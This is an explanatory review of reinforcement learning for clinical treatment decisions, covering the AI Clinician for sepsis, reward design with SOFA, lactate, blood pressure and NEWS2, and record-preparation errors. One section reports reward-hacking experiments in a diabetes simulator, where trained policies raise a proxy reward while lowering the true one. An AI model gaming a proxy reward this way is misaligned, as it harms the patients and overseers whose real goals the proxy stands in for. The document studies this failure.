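# Reward specification and generalisation failures in clinical reinforcement learning

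## How reinforcement learning turns patient records into treatment recommendations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that searches for a rule for making a series of decisions to maximise a total numerical reward. In games and robotics, a program usually learns by acting, observing the result and adjusting, but medical researchers mostly apply the same mathematics to the records of patients whom clinicians have already treated. The resulting rule recommends the next treatment based on the patient's current condition.

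More familiar medical uses of machine learning make predictions, such as which hospital patients are at risk of dying. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a prediction does not yield the best sequence of treatments, because the effect of one decision depends on the decisions that follow it. The usual example is sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) describes how an intensive-care doctor must decide whether and when to start and adjust antibiotics, intravenous fluids, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels). Each choice affects both the patient's health and the options that remain.

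### The parts of the problem

Researchers model treatment decisions as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transitions and rewards. For example, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of this kind that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor.

A state is a summary of the patient at one moment. Komorowski and colleagues divided each stay into four-hour steps and took 48 variables at each step, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and the fluids and drugs already given. A clustering algorithm then sorted these snapshots into 750 groups of similar patients, and the patient's state is the number of the group. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi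 and colleagues conceded that four hours is coarse and called it an initial trade-off between the data available and the ability to model acute changes.

An action is a treatment decision. For the AI Clinician, it combines the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose given in a four-hour step. Each has five levels, one for none and four for increasing doses, which makes 25 possible actions.

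The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that a patient in state s who receives treatment a will be in state s′ at the next step. The team estimated these probabilities by counting how often each transition occurred in the records, leaving out those that occurred fewer than five times. The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and treatment, so it leaves out any patient history that the 750 groups do not capture.

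The reward is a number attached to each step of care. The AI Clinician uses only a terminal reward, given at the end of an episode, of +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not. Many other systems add intermediate rewards, for example for better oxygenation. Komorowski and colleagues justified their choice by arguing that treatment aimed at short-term targets, such as blood pressure or urine output, can lead to worse long-term survival.

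A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. The AI Clinician uses a γ of 0.99, which gives late deaths nearly the same weight as early ones.

A policy is a rule that assigns each state a treatment, or a probability for each treatment. The clinicians who made the decisions in the records were, in effect, also following a policy, which researchers call the behaviour policy.

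With these parts in place, the quantity to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if a patient in state s receives treatment a now and a given policy governs every later decision. Computing it by listing every possible future would be hopeless. The Bellman equation avoids this by expressing each Q-value through the values one step later:

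Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. R(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′, and V(s′) is the average Q-value of the treatments the policy would give there. For the best possible policy, V(s′) is the highest Q-value available in s′. V is zero once the episode has ended.

The AI Clinician's designers solved these equations by policy iteration. The procedure starts from a random policy, calculates its values, switches every state to the treatment with the highest Q-value, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

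### One patient, three decisions

In an invented example, a patient develops sepsis from pneumonia. At hour 0 her blood pressure is low, and the clinician gives more than 530 mL of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. At hour 4 her blood pressure is still low, so the clinician cuts the fluid to between 180 and 530 mL and adds a vasopressor at 0.08 to 0.22 micrograms per kilogram per minute. At hour 8 her blood pressure is steady, and the clinician reduces both doses. The record ends after this third step, and she is alive at day 90. The rewards are 0, 0 and 100, so the return from hour 0 is 0.99² × 100, or about 98. If she had died, it would have been about −98. Episodes in the AI Clinician's data average about 14 steps, and a survivor's return from the start of a 14-step episode is about 88.

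A single return reveals little about any one of the three decisions, since the patient might have survived under other doses. The learning comes from pooling many patients who passed through the same states. Suppose that, among past patients in her hour-4 state, 60% of those who received more fluid alone moved to a "stabilising" state with a value of 80, and 40% to a "deteriorating" state with a value of −20. The Q-value of more fluid alone is then

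0.99 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × (−20)) = 39.6

If 70% of those who received moderate fluid and a vasopressor stabilised, the same calculation gives 49.5, and the policy recommends the vasopressor. The reliability of that recommendation depends on how many patients received each treatment. If only ten patients in this state had received the combination, the 70% would be seven people, and the two treatments would tie if one of those seven had deteriorated instead.

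### Learning from records alone

Many later systems do without a table of transition probabilities. They use Q-learning, which starts from rough Q-values and corrects them one recorded step at a time:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which uses the observed reward and the best Q-value in the next state. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap each update closes. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the Q-values. Riachi and colleagues note that the tabular procedure is guaranteed to find the best policy only if it visits every combination of state and treatment infinitely often.

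Learning by trial and error takes only computing time in a simulator, but on a ward it would mean repeatedly giving patients treatments that their doctors think are wrong, to see what happens. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* explains that, for safety and ethical reasons, researchers usually train and evaluate clinical policies on a fixed set of historical data. This approach is called offline reinforcement learning. There are exceptions where a poor choice does little harm, such as mobile-health programmes that randomise the timing of reminders and activity suggestions.

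Records cover only what clinicians did, and they cover it unevenly. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) counts how often each treatment was recorded for each patient state in the data behind ICU-Sepsis, a public sepsis model built from the same database as the AI Clinician. The model has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, which makes 17,825 combinations. Only 2,238 of these, about one in eight, occurred more than 20 times in the records. For the rest, the model's builders had to assume what the treatment would do.

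Researchers face the same obstacle in evaluating a finished policy as in training it, because nobody has yet treated patients according to it. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under a different policy, here the clinicians', to estimate how the new policy would perform. Researchers can then compare candidate policies and reject bad ones before any of them guides a patient's treatment.

### What the AI Clinician's designers claimed

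Komorowski and colleagues trained the system on 17,083 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from one Boston teaching hospital. They used 80% of these admissions to build 500 versions, each with a different clustering of the patients, and the remaining 20% to pick the version whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound. They then tested that version on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals. The second database did not record survival at 90 days, so they used death in hospital instead.

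On a scale from −100 to +100, the team estimated the value of the clinicians' treatment at 56.9 and that of the AI Clinician's policy at 84.5. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Patients in the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones, and it rose as doses diverged in either direction. The team concluded that the system's choices had a reliably higher value, on average, than clinicians' choices, and that its recommendations were individualised and interpretable and could improve outcomes.

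With +100 for survival and −100 for death, the estimated gain of 27.6 points corresponds, before discounting, to about 14 more survivors in every 100 patients. In the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died before discharge, so a gain of that size would mean preventing most of these deaths just by changing the doses of two common treatments. According to the same paper, every attempt over the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce sepsis mortality had failed. The estimate could still be right, but these facts are a good reason to examine how it was produced.

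The finding on matching doses is weaker support for the recommendations than it looks, because a patient with an unusually difficult illness may both receive unusual doses and be more likely to die, however good the recommendation is. Komorowski and colleagues later pointed out that the measure also averaged the dose gap over the whole stay, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and then a litre less counted as a match.

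The original AI Clinician paper called for prospective trials, and the designers' 2019 reply described the system as "nowhere near ready as a medical device". Other groups have since examined it closely. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the system and found that it predicted clinically implausible recoveries.

### Other applications

Sepsis remains the most common test case. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) studied the narrower question of when patients already on one vasopressor should start a second, using records from 232 hospitals.

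In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) trained policies to choose ventilator settings, using a reward based on ventilator-free days and physiological targets. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines a terminal reward with intermediate ones. For sedation and pain relief, *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) describes policies that set hourly doses of four types of drug, learned from 47,144 intensive-care stays.

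Other studies apply reinforcement learning to insulin dosing. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports a policy trained on the records of 5,228 surgical patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* went as far as a trial of 16 people with diabetes, which had no control group.

The sequence of decisions can be very short. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) modelled the choice of clot-preventing drugs after a stroke as two decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, with six options at each. The action does not have to be a drug. In the simulated consultations in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026), a language model decides which finding to request next and when to stop and commit to a course of action.

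Zhao (2026) reviewed work across these areas in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* and concluded that the field has produced many policies but little evidence from actual interventions. Acute-care studies typically train policies on one or two intensive-care databases and report estimated returns.

### Wrong rewards and wrong values

A policy that comes out of this process can be unsafe for two reasons that call for different remedies.

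One problem is reward misspecification, where the policy that scores highest is not the one that clinicians and patients would want. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of a reward based only on reaching blood-pressure targets, which could produce a policy that overdoses vasopressors and causes long-term harm. The error is in the reward term, R, of the Bellman equation. Training on more records does not correct it, because the algorithm still optimises the same reward and only identifies the wrong policy more precisely.

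The other is generalisation failure, in which the reward is right but the learned values are inaccurate where the policy acts. One cause is population shift, a difference between the patients, practice or records used for training and those met in use. A policy may therefore work poorly at a different hospital, or at the same hospital a year later, once standards of treatment have changed. The values can also be inaccurate at the original hospital because of action shift, which occurs when the policy chooses treatments that clinicians seldom gave to similar patients. In both cases the estimates of P or Q are wrong, and rewriting the reward does not correct them.

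A model can pass a demanding test and may still fail to generalise. When Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient courses under the clinicians' own policy, the AI Clinician's transition table gave a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This simulation covers the treatments that clinicians usually gave, where the counts are largest. It does not show how accurate the table is under a policy that gives vasopressors nearly twice as often. Zhao makes the same distinction between predictive generalisation, which is accuracy in a new population, and policy generalisation, which is accuracy in the states that patients reach because the policy has changed their treatment.

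In practice the two faults can be hard to separate. Riachi and colleagues describe a sepsis policy that recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Its designers attributed this to the small number of severe cases in the data, which would make it a failure of generalisation. Gottesman and co-workers also blamed the reward, which subtracted points for high scores on a scale of organ failure. Severely ill patients had high scores and received aggressive treatment, so aggressive treatment was associated with low rewards. The records contained no severely ill patients who went without such treatment, so the data could not show that withholding it was worse.

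## How clinical rewards are written and where they go wrong

Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, in *Reward the Reward Designer*, point out that medicine, unlike a game, has no natural score to maximise. Researchers have to build one from what hospitals record, such as deaths, laboratory results, vital signs and discharge dates. Most of these are proxies for the outcome clinicians care about. Survival is itself such an outcome, but it leaves out much of what patients want.

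### Survival alone

The simplest reward in common use, from the AI Clinician, is +100 if the patient is alive at day 90 and −100 if the patient has died. The reward is the same for a patient who survives with severe brain damage as for one who recovers fully, and the same for a death after failed treatment as for the death of a patient who had asked for comfort care only. The highest-scoring policy will therefore keep treating a dying patient for as long as treatment adds any chance of survival to day 90.

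Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri (2023), in *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, excluded patients whose treatment had apparently been stopped because they were not recovering. They identified these as patients who died within 24 hours of the end of the record and had earlier received a vasopressor, but none in the last 24 hours. Excluding them makes a model less likely to mistake the withdrawal of treatment for the cause of death, but the reward still cannot represent a patient who prefers comfort.

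A survival reward also depends on when researchers measure survival. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) replaced 90-day survival with survival to hospital discharge to strengthen the link between treatments and outcomes. That definition counts patients as survivors even if they are discharged to a hospice and die a week later.

A survival reward is also sparse because each patient provides only one informative number, at the end, which must be shared among about 14 pairs of doses in the AI Clinician's data. A single decision usually changes the chance of survival only slightly, so its effect is hard to see among all the other causes of death. Even a randomised trial needs about 5,000 patients per treatment, by the usual statistical standards, to detect a fall in mortality from 16% to 14%. The AI Clinician's dataset had about 17,000 admissions to cover every combination of state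 and treatment.

Luo and colleagues found signs of this difficulty in their models. When they used a large terminal reward, the worst errors in the estimated values clustered among the highest estimates, which suggested to them that the models had not captured whether patients would live or die.

The usual remedy is to add intermediate rewards, such as one for oxygenation, which can respond within minutes of a change in ventilator settings, before many other decisions have intervened. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes how experts typically adjust such rewards until the algorithm learns faster and scores better on the true task. A reward fitted to one algorithm in this way may mislead another.

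### Severity scores and vital signs

For sepsis, many researchers reward changes in the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems on a total scale of 0 to 24. Some add blood lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. Luo and colleagues give a version from the literature:

r = −0.025 × [1 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

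The last step adds +15 for survival or −15 for death. The tanh function maps any change in lactate to a value between −1 and 1.

With these constants, a one-point rise in SOFA lowers the reward by 0.125, while a 1 mmol/L rise in lactate lowers it by 1.52. The lactate rise therefore counts about as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA, the equivalent of three organ systems going from normal to the worst grade.

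The formula also rewards some swings in lactate that leave it unchanged overall. If lactate jumps by 4 mmol/L in one step, the tanh function limits the penalty to 2.0. If it then falls by 1 mmol/L in each of the next four steps, the policy receives 6.1. The net gain is about 4 points, more than a quarter of the reward for survival, even though lactate is back where it started. It is doubtful that any treatment could steer lactate this way, but a policy that allowed sudden deterioration followed by slow recovery would score better than one that kept the patient stable. Potential-based shaping avoids this by constructing intermediate rewards so that they cancel out over such a cycle.

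Vital signs offer an even more direct target. Drudi and colleagues built two versions of the AI Clinician's design that differed only in the reward. One used survival alone. The other kept the ±100 and added a penalty whenever mean arterial pressure (MAP, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat) fell below the guideline target of 65 mmHg:

r = MAP − 65 if MAP is below 65, and 0 otherwise

Among patients with low blood pressure, the policy trained with the penalty chose vasopressor doses above 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute 37% of the time, compared with 21% for the survival-only policy. It chose no fluid 28% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the survival-only policy. Clinicians gave these patients no vasopressor in 67% of cases.

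One would expect this behaviour from a policy that optimises blood pressure, since vasopressors raise it directly. Under the formula, one four-hour step at 55 mmHg carries a 10-point penalty, and survival scores 200 points more than death, so avoiding that step offsets a 5-percentage-point increase in the risk of death. Much of the harm of low blood pressure comes from the deaths it causes, which the terminal reward already counts.

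Drudi and colleagues read their result more favourably, suggesting that aggressive vasopressor doses may be desirable. The lower confidence bound on the blood-pressure policy's estimated value was 88.64, against 86.01 for the survival-only policy, even though the added penalty can only reduce a score. Their inference is weak because policy iteration finds the exact optimum of a tabular model. If both versions used the same states and transitions, no policy could beat the survival-only policy on survival within that model. The higher bound would then have to come from noise in the estimates or errors in the model, and neither is evidence that higher doses help patients.

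The problem is worst when a treatment changes the measurement without changing the disease. *medR* (2026), which proposes an automated method of reward design, uses estimated kidney filtration as the conventional step-by-step reward for dialysis. Laboratories calculate that estimate from creatinine in the blood, and dialysis removes creatinine. A policy can therefore earn reward by dialysing more, whether or not the kidneys recover. Severity scores can also end up measuring how sick the patient was to begin with.

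### Length of stay

Hospitals care about length of stay, and the simplest way to reward short stays is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each day in hospital. Zhao warns that this can reward premature discharge. If the episode ends at discharge, sending a patient home early stops the deductions, and the reward doesn't account for a later readmission or death. Rewarding each day a patient spends alive and out of hospital, up to a fixed date, would remove most of that incentive.

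A reward can have the same flaw without mentioning length of stay. Luo and colleagues tested a reward based on NEWS2, an early-warning score that British hospitals calculate from vital signs. They rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1 and used

r = −NEWS2, with a further −1 at the last step if the patient died

They chose this form because it keeps the focus on mortality and needs no weights. However, every recorded step subtracts something, so long episodes score badly. Before discounting, a patient who stays at 0.3 for 14 steps and recovers has a return of −4.2, while one who deteriorates at 0.6 for three steps and dies has a higher return of −2.8. In the test data, the clinicians' average return was −4.39, and death can account for at most 1 point of that.

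### What the weights decide

Most rewards that mix outcomes with physiology are weighted sums. In an invented example, a policy must choose between two ventilator settings. Setting A earns 0.3 in oxygenation reward and has an expected terminal reward of 0.60. Setting B earns 0.1 and 0.68. With weight w on oxygenation, the totals are

A: 0.3w + 0.60

B: 0.1w + 0.68

A and B have equal expected returns when 0.2w = 0.08, or w = 0.4. At w = 0.3 the policy chooses B, which returns 0.71 compared with 0.69 for A. At w = 0.5 it chooses A, which returns 0.75 compared with 0.73 for B. If the terminal reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, choosing A leads to eight more deaths per 100 patients than choosing B.

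No amount of patient data can settle whether w should be 0.3 or 0.5, because the data show what each setting leads to, not how much an improvement in oxygenation is worth. If oxygenation is included only to aid learning, because it predicts survival, the term is useful only while the survival figures of 0.60 and 0.68 are uncertain. If those figures were exact, the right weight would be zero. A weight chosen to aid learning can also override a real difference in survival.

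The effect of the weight w also depends on the measurement scale and the number of time steps. If oxygenation were measured in percentage points instead of fractions, the same w would count for 100 times as much. If the reward is added hourly, it is added ten times as often for a patient ventilated for ten days as for one ventilated for one day, while the terminal reward is added only once for each patient.

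Zhao recommends making sensitivity to the reward a primary analysis. If small changes to the reward produce qualitatively different policies, Zhao argues, the study has found a specification problem rather than a winning policy. In the example, a study that reported only w = 0.5 would present A as the optimal setting, and readers could not tell that B is optimal at w = 0.3.

### Changing the reward and nothing else

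In the largest comparison of rewards on real sepsis records, Luo and colleagues trained policies on MIMIC-III data under three rewards: survival alone, the SOFA and lactate formula, and NEWS2. They compared four offline reinforcement learning algorithms with a model that imitated clinicians and with five naive rules, such as choosing treatments at random or always giving the maximum dose. The comparison used nine performance measures, 13 patient groups and five repetitions, for a total of 17,550 evaluations.

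The best algorithm depended on the reward, so a researcher who tested only one reward could have found any of three methods to be the best. On the full test set, a standard deep Q-network came first most often under NEWS2. Under the survival reward, conservative Q-learning came first most often. This variant deliberately underestimates the value of treatments missing from the data. With SOFA and lactate, the imitation model came first more often than any reinforcement learning algorithm.

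The study does not establish which reward leads to better care, because its evaluation method was unreliable. Under NEWS2, choosing treatments at random had an estimated return of −3.84, better than the clinicians' −4.39. That estimate came from importance sampling, which gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen. The deep Q-network did slightly better than random, at −3.79, but almost never chose the same treatment as the clinicians. Luo and colleagues concluded that such results cast doubt on the evaluation methods.

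A simulator avoids that difficulty, because researchers can run a policy and count what happens. Lee and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward*, modelled 200 patients over 30 days. Resistant bacteria spread between patients, and each day a policy picks one of three hypothetical antibiotics for each patient. The reward is

R = w₁ × efficacy − w₂ × resistance − w₃ × cost − w₄ × adverse effects

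where resistance = η × (ρᵢ + 20ρ²). Here ρᵢ is the resistant share of the patient's own bacteria, ρ is the ward average of that share, and η sets the strength of the penalty. For half of the simulated prescribers the four weights are 1.9, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.1.

The efficacy term also adds a fixed 15 points when a severely ill patient receives the strongest drug and subtracts 80 when a mildly ill one does. Both amounts are far larger than the resistance penalty. At the main setting of η = 0.4, with a resistant share of one half, the penalty is about 4 points after weighting, compared with 28.5 for the bonus and 152 for the deduction. As one would expect from these amounts, the trained policy gave the strongest drug to almost all severe cases and the weakest to about 97% of mild ones. Compared with random prescribing, it reduced the average resistant share on day 30 from 62.6% to 48.2% and raised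 the cure rate from 32.9% to 48.2%.

Lee and Liu then trained separate policies with η at 0.2, 1.5 and 3.5. The policy with the highest penalty on resistance ended with more resistance and fewer cures than the other two, though it still did better than random prescribing and two fixed rules. It had almost stopped using the strongest drug. Lee and Liu suggest that severe infections therefore cleared slowly, which gave resistant bacteria more time to spread. The published parameters fit this account, since resistant bacteria in moderate and severe cases shrink under the strongest drug and grow under the other two when the bacterial load is well below its maximum.

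Fewer cures could simply be the price of a heavier penalty. More resistance is harder to explain. Write a policy's total reward as A − ηB, where B is the resistance accumulated over the episode and A is everything else. If policy 1 is the best possible at η₁ and policy 2 is the best possible at a higher η₂, then

A₁ − η₁B₁ ≥ A₂ − η₁B₂

A₂ − η₂B₂ ≥ A₁ − η₂B₁

Adding the two lines gives (η₂ − η₁)(B₁ − B₂) ≥ 0, so B₂ cannot be larger than B₁. If training succeeds, a heavier penalty cannot increase the accumulated resistance. An increase therefore points to a failure of training, which is plausible here because each setting had only one training run, with no fixed random seed.

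The objective could still be at fault, because Lee and Liu report figures for day 30, while the penalty accumulates over the whole month. The penalty counts the share of bacteria that are resistant, which rises whenever a drug kills susceptible bacteria. At the published kill rates, that share rises more slowly under the weakest drug than under the strongest. A heavy penalty therefore favours avoiding the strongest drug in the short term, even if resistance is worse by the end of the month.

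Researchers could separate the two explanations by running all three policies and scoring them with the η = 3.5 reward. If the policy trained at 0.2 or 1.5 scored highest, training had failed at 3.5. If the policy trained at 3.5 scored highest, it had done what the reward specified and the reward was wrong. Lee and Liu have released their code and trained policies, so the test would take little work.

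### Reward hacking in a diabetes simulator

The best-known experiments on reward hacking with a medical task use a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) included this task among the four in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for the four tasks and trained policy networks of increasing size on them. In five of the nine cases, larger networks scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one.

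In the diabetes task, the policy reads a glucose monitor every five minutes and decides how much insulin to give. The reward labels are surprising to a medical reader because the "flawed" reward was a standard measure of the risk from abnormal glucose, while the "true" reward was the cost to a patient short of money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low glucose but used more insulin, and the total cost rose. At those prices, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. Many doctors would call the result good treatment at a high price, so it is a weak example of medical harm, but it shows that whether a policy is hacking its reward depends on whose goal counts as the true one.

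*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reversed the roles, making the patient's health the true reward and using a proxy that prioritises saving money on insulin. It defines reward hacking as occurring when the proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour, but optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

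| Policy in the diabetes simulator | True reward (thousands, higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with its choice of doses kept close to the base policy's | −74.8 to −73.4 |
| Trained on the proxy, with the resulting glucose levels and doses kept close to the base policy's | −48.9 to −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

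The third row shows that a policy can resemble ordinary care at every step without improving on it. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that giving slightly less insulin each time looks like a small change, but over many steps it can take glucose far outside the healthy range. Keeping the patient's states close to those seen under ordinary care worked much better.

Researchers working with hospital records often justify a severity score by showing that it predicts death among past patients. The proxy in the insulin experiment could have passed a similar check, because it tracked health under ordinary treatment. It stopped tracking health only when a policy pushed the patient into states that ordinary treatment seldom produces.

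*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same simulator, with a proxy that covers the cost of both insulin and hospital visits. Such rewards are still hard to write with current language models. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill used Google's Gemini 3 to write rewards for three tasks, including insulin dosing. Even when the model was given an extremely detailed description of the goal, its rewards were often no closer to the intended one than those it wrote with no description. Learning the reward from preferences worked better.

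### Is reward design the bottleneck?

Basu and colleagues argue that reward engineering is the bottleneck in applying reinforcement learning to clinical data collected over time. They want researchers to benchmark and publish reward designs, and to receive credit for them as contributions in their own right. Results from the diabetes simulator support their argument. Even with unlimited data, replacing the proxy reward with the true one raised the score from −599.0 to −43.4. A stronger algorithm would not have done the same, since Pan and colleagues found that greater capability often made the outcome worse.

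Hospital records are a harder test of the claim. The AI Clinician's reward is about as uncontroversial as a clinical reward can be, but when Ji and colleagues rebuilt the system, they found a bias towards predicting discharge and towards high vasopressor doses, which they thought might come from small samples. A better reward would not add patients to the data or fix an evaluation method that ranks random treatment above clinicians. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) treats it as an open question whether public data can yield sound sepsis policies at all.

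A wrong reward is enough to ruin a policy, but reinforcement learning for sepsis has not produced a trustworthy policy even when the reward was defensible.

Researchers add SOFA scores and blood pressure to rewards largely because survival is too sparse a signal for the number of patients they have. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2020) deals with the same shortage of data by considering only rewards whose resulting policies perform close to past care and can be evaluated with confidence from existing records. The paper uses this method to design a reward for weaning patients from ventilators. The method protects patients from extreme policies, but it may exclude the reward they would choose if the records can't support it.

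## How preparing patient records for training distorts the policy

A hospital record is a list of events at irregular times, such as a blood pressure at 08:30, a new infusion at 09:00 and a laboratory result at 11:10. Before an algorithm can learn from it, researchers decide where the record starts and ends, divide it into equal time steps, and summarise each step as one state and one action. If they do this badly, the algorithm learns from patient histories that never happened, and the policy can be wrong even when the reward is right and the dataset includes plenty of patients.

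### Checking simulated patients against the notes

The rebuilt version of the AI Clinician provides clinical examples of such errors. Ji and colleagues ran the designers' public code on 20,090 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III and examined the result with a method they call trajectory inspection, which uses the transition table to simulate patients. Each simulation starts from a real patient's state, applies the treatment the policy recommends, draws the next state at random from the transition probabilities, and repeats until the stay ends or reaches 20 steps. Clinicians can then compare several simulated courses with the patient's real course and notes.

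The team used two rules to decide which patients to examine. The first selected states where the policy recommends a treatment that is much more aggressive than usual care and that clinicians chose at most 1% of the time. The second selected patients who did far better in simulation than in reality. The team ran five simulations for every patient in the test set and ranked the starting states by the average gap between simulated and actual reward. Because both rules select extreme cases, the two patients described in detail illustrate what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

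One patient was a woman recovering from coronary bypass surgery. Her measurements put her in a state that is close to normal apart from a slightly raised white cell count. In that state, clinicians most often gave no vasopressor and 30 mL of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep a drip open. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Her doctors had used both treatments about eight hours into her stay, but had greatly reduced or stopped them by hour 20, when the simulations begin. Radiology notes had already reported signs of fluid in her lungs, and her doctors later gave diuretics to remove fluid. She went home in good condition five days after the operation. Restarting large doses would probably have raised her risk of fluid overload.

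The simulated courses were also implausible in themselves. In two of the five, the patient left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor, and in most she was still on the drug at discharge. Doctors normally wean a patient off vasopressors and watch her for a while before discharging her. Vasopressors act within about half an hour, and her real blood pressure rose after a dose, but in the simulations it hardly changed at the next step.

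The other patient was a man who had collapsed. Doctors ruled out a heart attack and found a large amount of fluid around his right lung and a mass in the lung, which proved to be stage IIIA cancer. Draining the fluid helped quickly, and they began to reduce his vasopressors after 44 hours. But the cancer remained, and he, his family and his doctors eventually decided against further aggressive treatment. He moved to comfort care 12 days after the period covered by the training data and died soon afterwards.

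He was alive at 90 days in all five simulations, two of which ended after four hours and another after twelve. The policy only restricted fluids and vasopressors, which could not have cured the cancer that killed him. His state did not include the cancer. The AI Clinician paper lists a score for coexisting illnesses among its 48 variables, but Ji and colleagues found that the public code omits it.

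### How cut-off records teach early discharge

Two patients are too few to show that a model is faulty, so the team looked for a cause in the full dataset and found one in how the code ends a record.

Each record covers at most 20 four-hour steps, from 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to 52 hours after it. Many patients were still in intensive care at the end of that period. For each of these patients, the code adds one more transition, from the last recorded state to "alive at 90 days" or "dead at 90 days". The training data omits the rest of the stay, which may have lasted another two weeks.

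The transition table does not include the time step, so it cannot represent that every remaining record ends at step 20. It can only give each pair of state and treatment a single probability of ending, averaged over all steps, and this average is too high for every step before the last.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose patients on high vasopressor doses pass through a certain critical state 400 times during the first 19 steps, and the stay ends on four of those visits. Another 100 patients are in the same state at step 20, where the cut-off ends all their records. The table counts 104 endings in 500 visits, or about 21%, when the real figure is 1%. A simulated patient who remains in this state has a 50% chance of the stay ending within 12 hours, compared with 3% in reality. If 60 of the 100 cut-off patients were alive at day 90 after weeks of further care, the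 model attributes their survival to the doses in the last recorded window.

To check whether the transition table, rather than the policy, was at fault, Ji and colleagues simulated patients under the clinicians' own policy. The simulated lengths of stay should have matched those in the training data, which had a bell-shaped distribution. Instead, short stays were the most common and longer ones became steadily rarer, as one would expect if a stay had a similar chance of ending at every step. The designers' 2019 reply had checked the table against the average length of stay, which can match even when the distributions differ.

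The simulated courses differed from the real ones more in treatment at discharge than in length. Of the 8,271 training records that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9% ended with the patient on a vasopressor, compared with 52.8% of simulated courses with the same outcome under the learned policy. For large vasopressor doses, the figures were 2.6% and 31.2%.

The cut-off can explain only part of this gap, since even among the 1,714 cut-off records of patients who survived, 10.3% ended on a vasopressor. The four-hour step also contributes. The recorded action is the highest dose given in the window, so a drug that doctors stopped after ten minutes looks the same as one still running when the patient left. The policy probably accounts for much of the rest. It gives vasopressors more often to begin with, and it selects the doses after which the table predicts a quick and successful exit, including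 those for which the prediction is wrong. Ji and colleagues did not retrain the system on repaired records, so the size of each cause's contribution is unknown.

The obvious fix is to follow every patient to actual discharge. Omitting the artificial last transition is easier, but the model would then learn nothing from the outcomes of long-stay patients, many of whom are among the sickest.

### A state that already contains the response

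Researchers also have to decide which measurements belong with which treatment. Here is an invented timeline for one patient, with mean arterial pressure in mmHg:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:00 | Pressure 73 |
| 07:00 | Pressure 71 |
| 08:30 | Pressure 55 |
| 09:00 | Clinician starts a vasopressor |
| 10:00 | Pressure 68 |
| 11:30 | Pressure 70 |
| 13:00 | Pressure 71 |
| 15:00 | Pressure 71 |

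With four-hour steps, the simplest approach takes the state and the treatment from the same window. The three blood pressure readings between 08:00 and 12:00 average 64, so the training data show a clinician giving a vasopressor to a patient with a pressure of 64, when the clinician acted on a reading of 55. Two of the three readings were taken after the drug was started and already reflect its effect.

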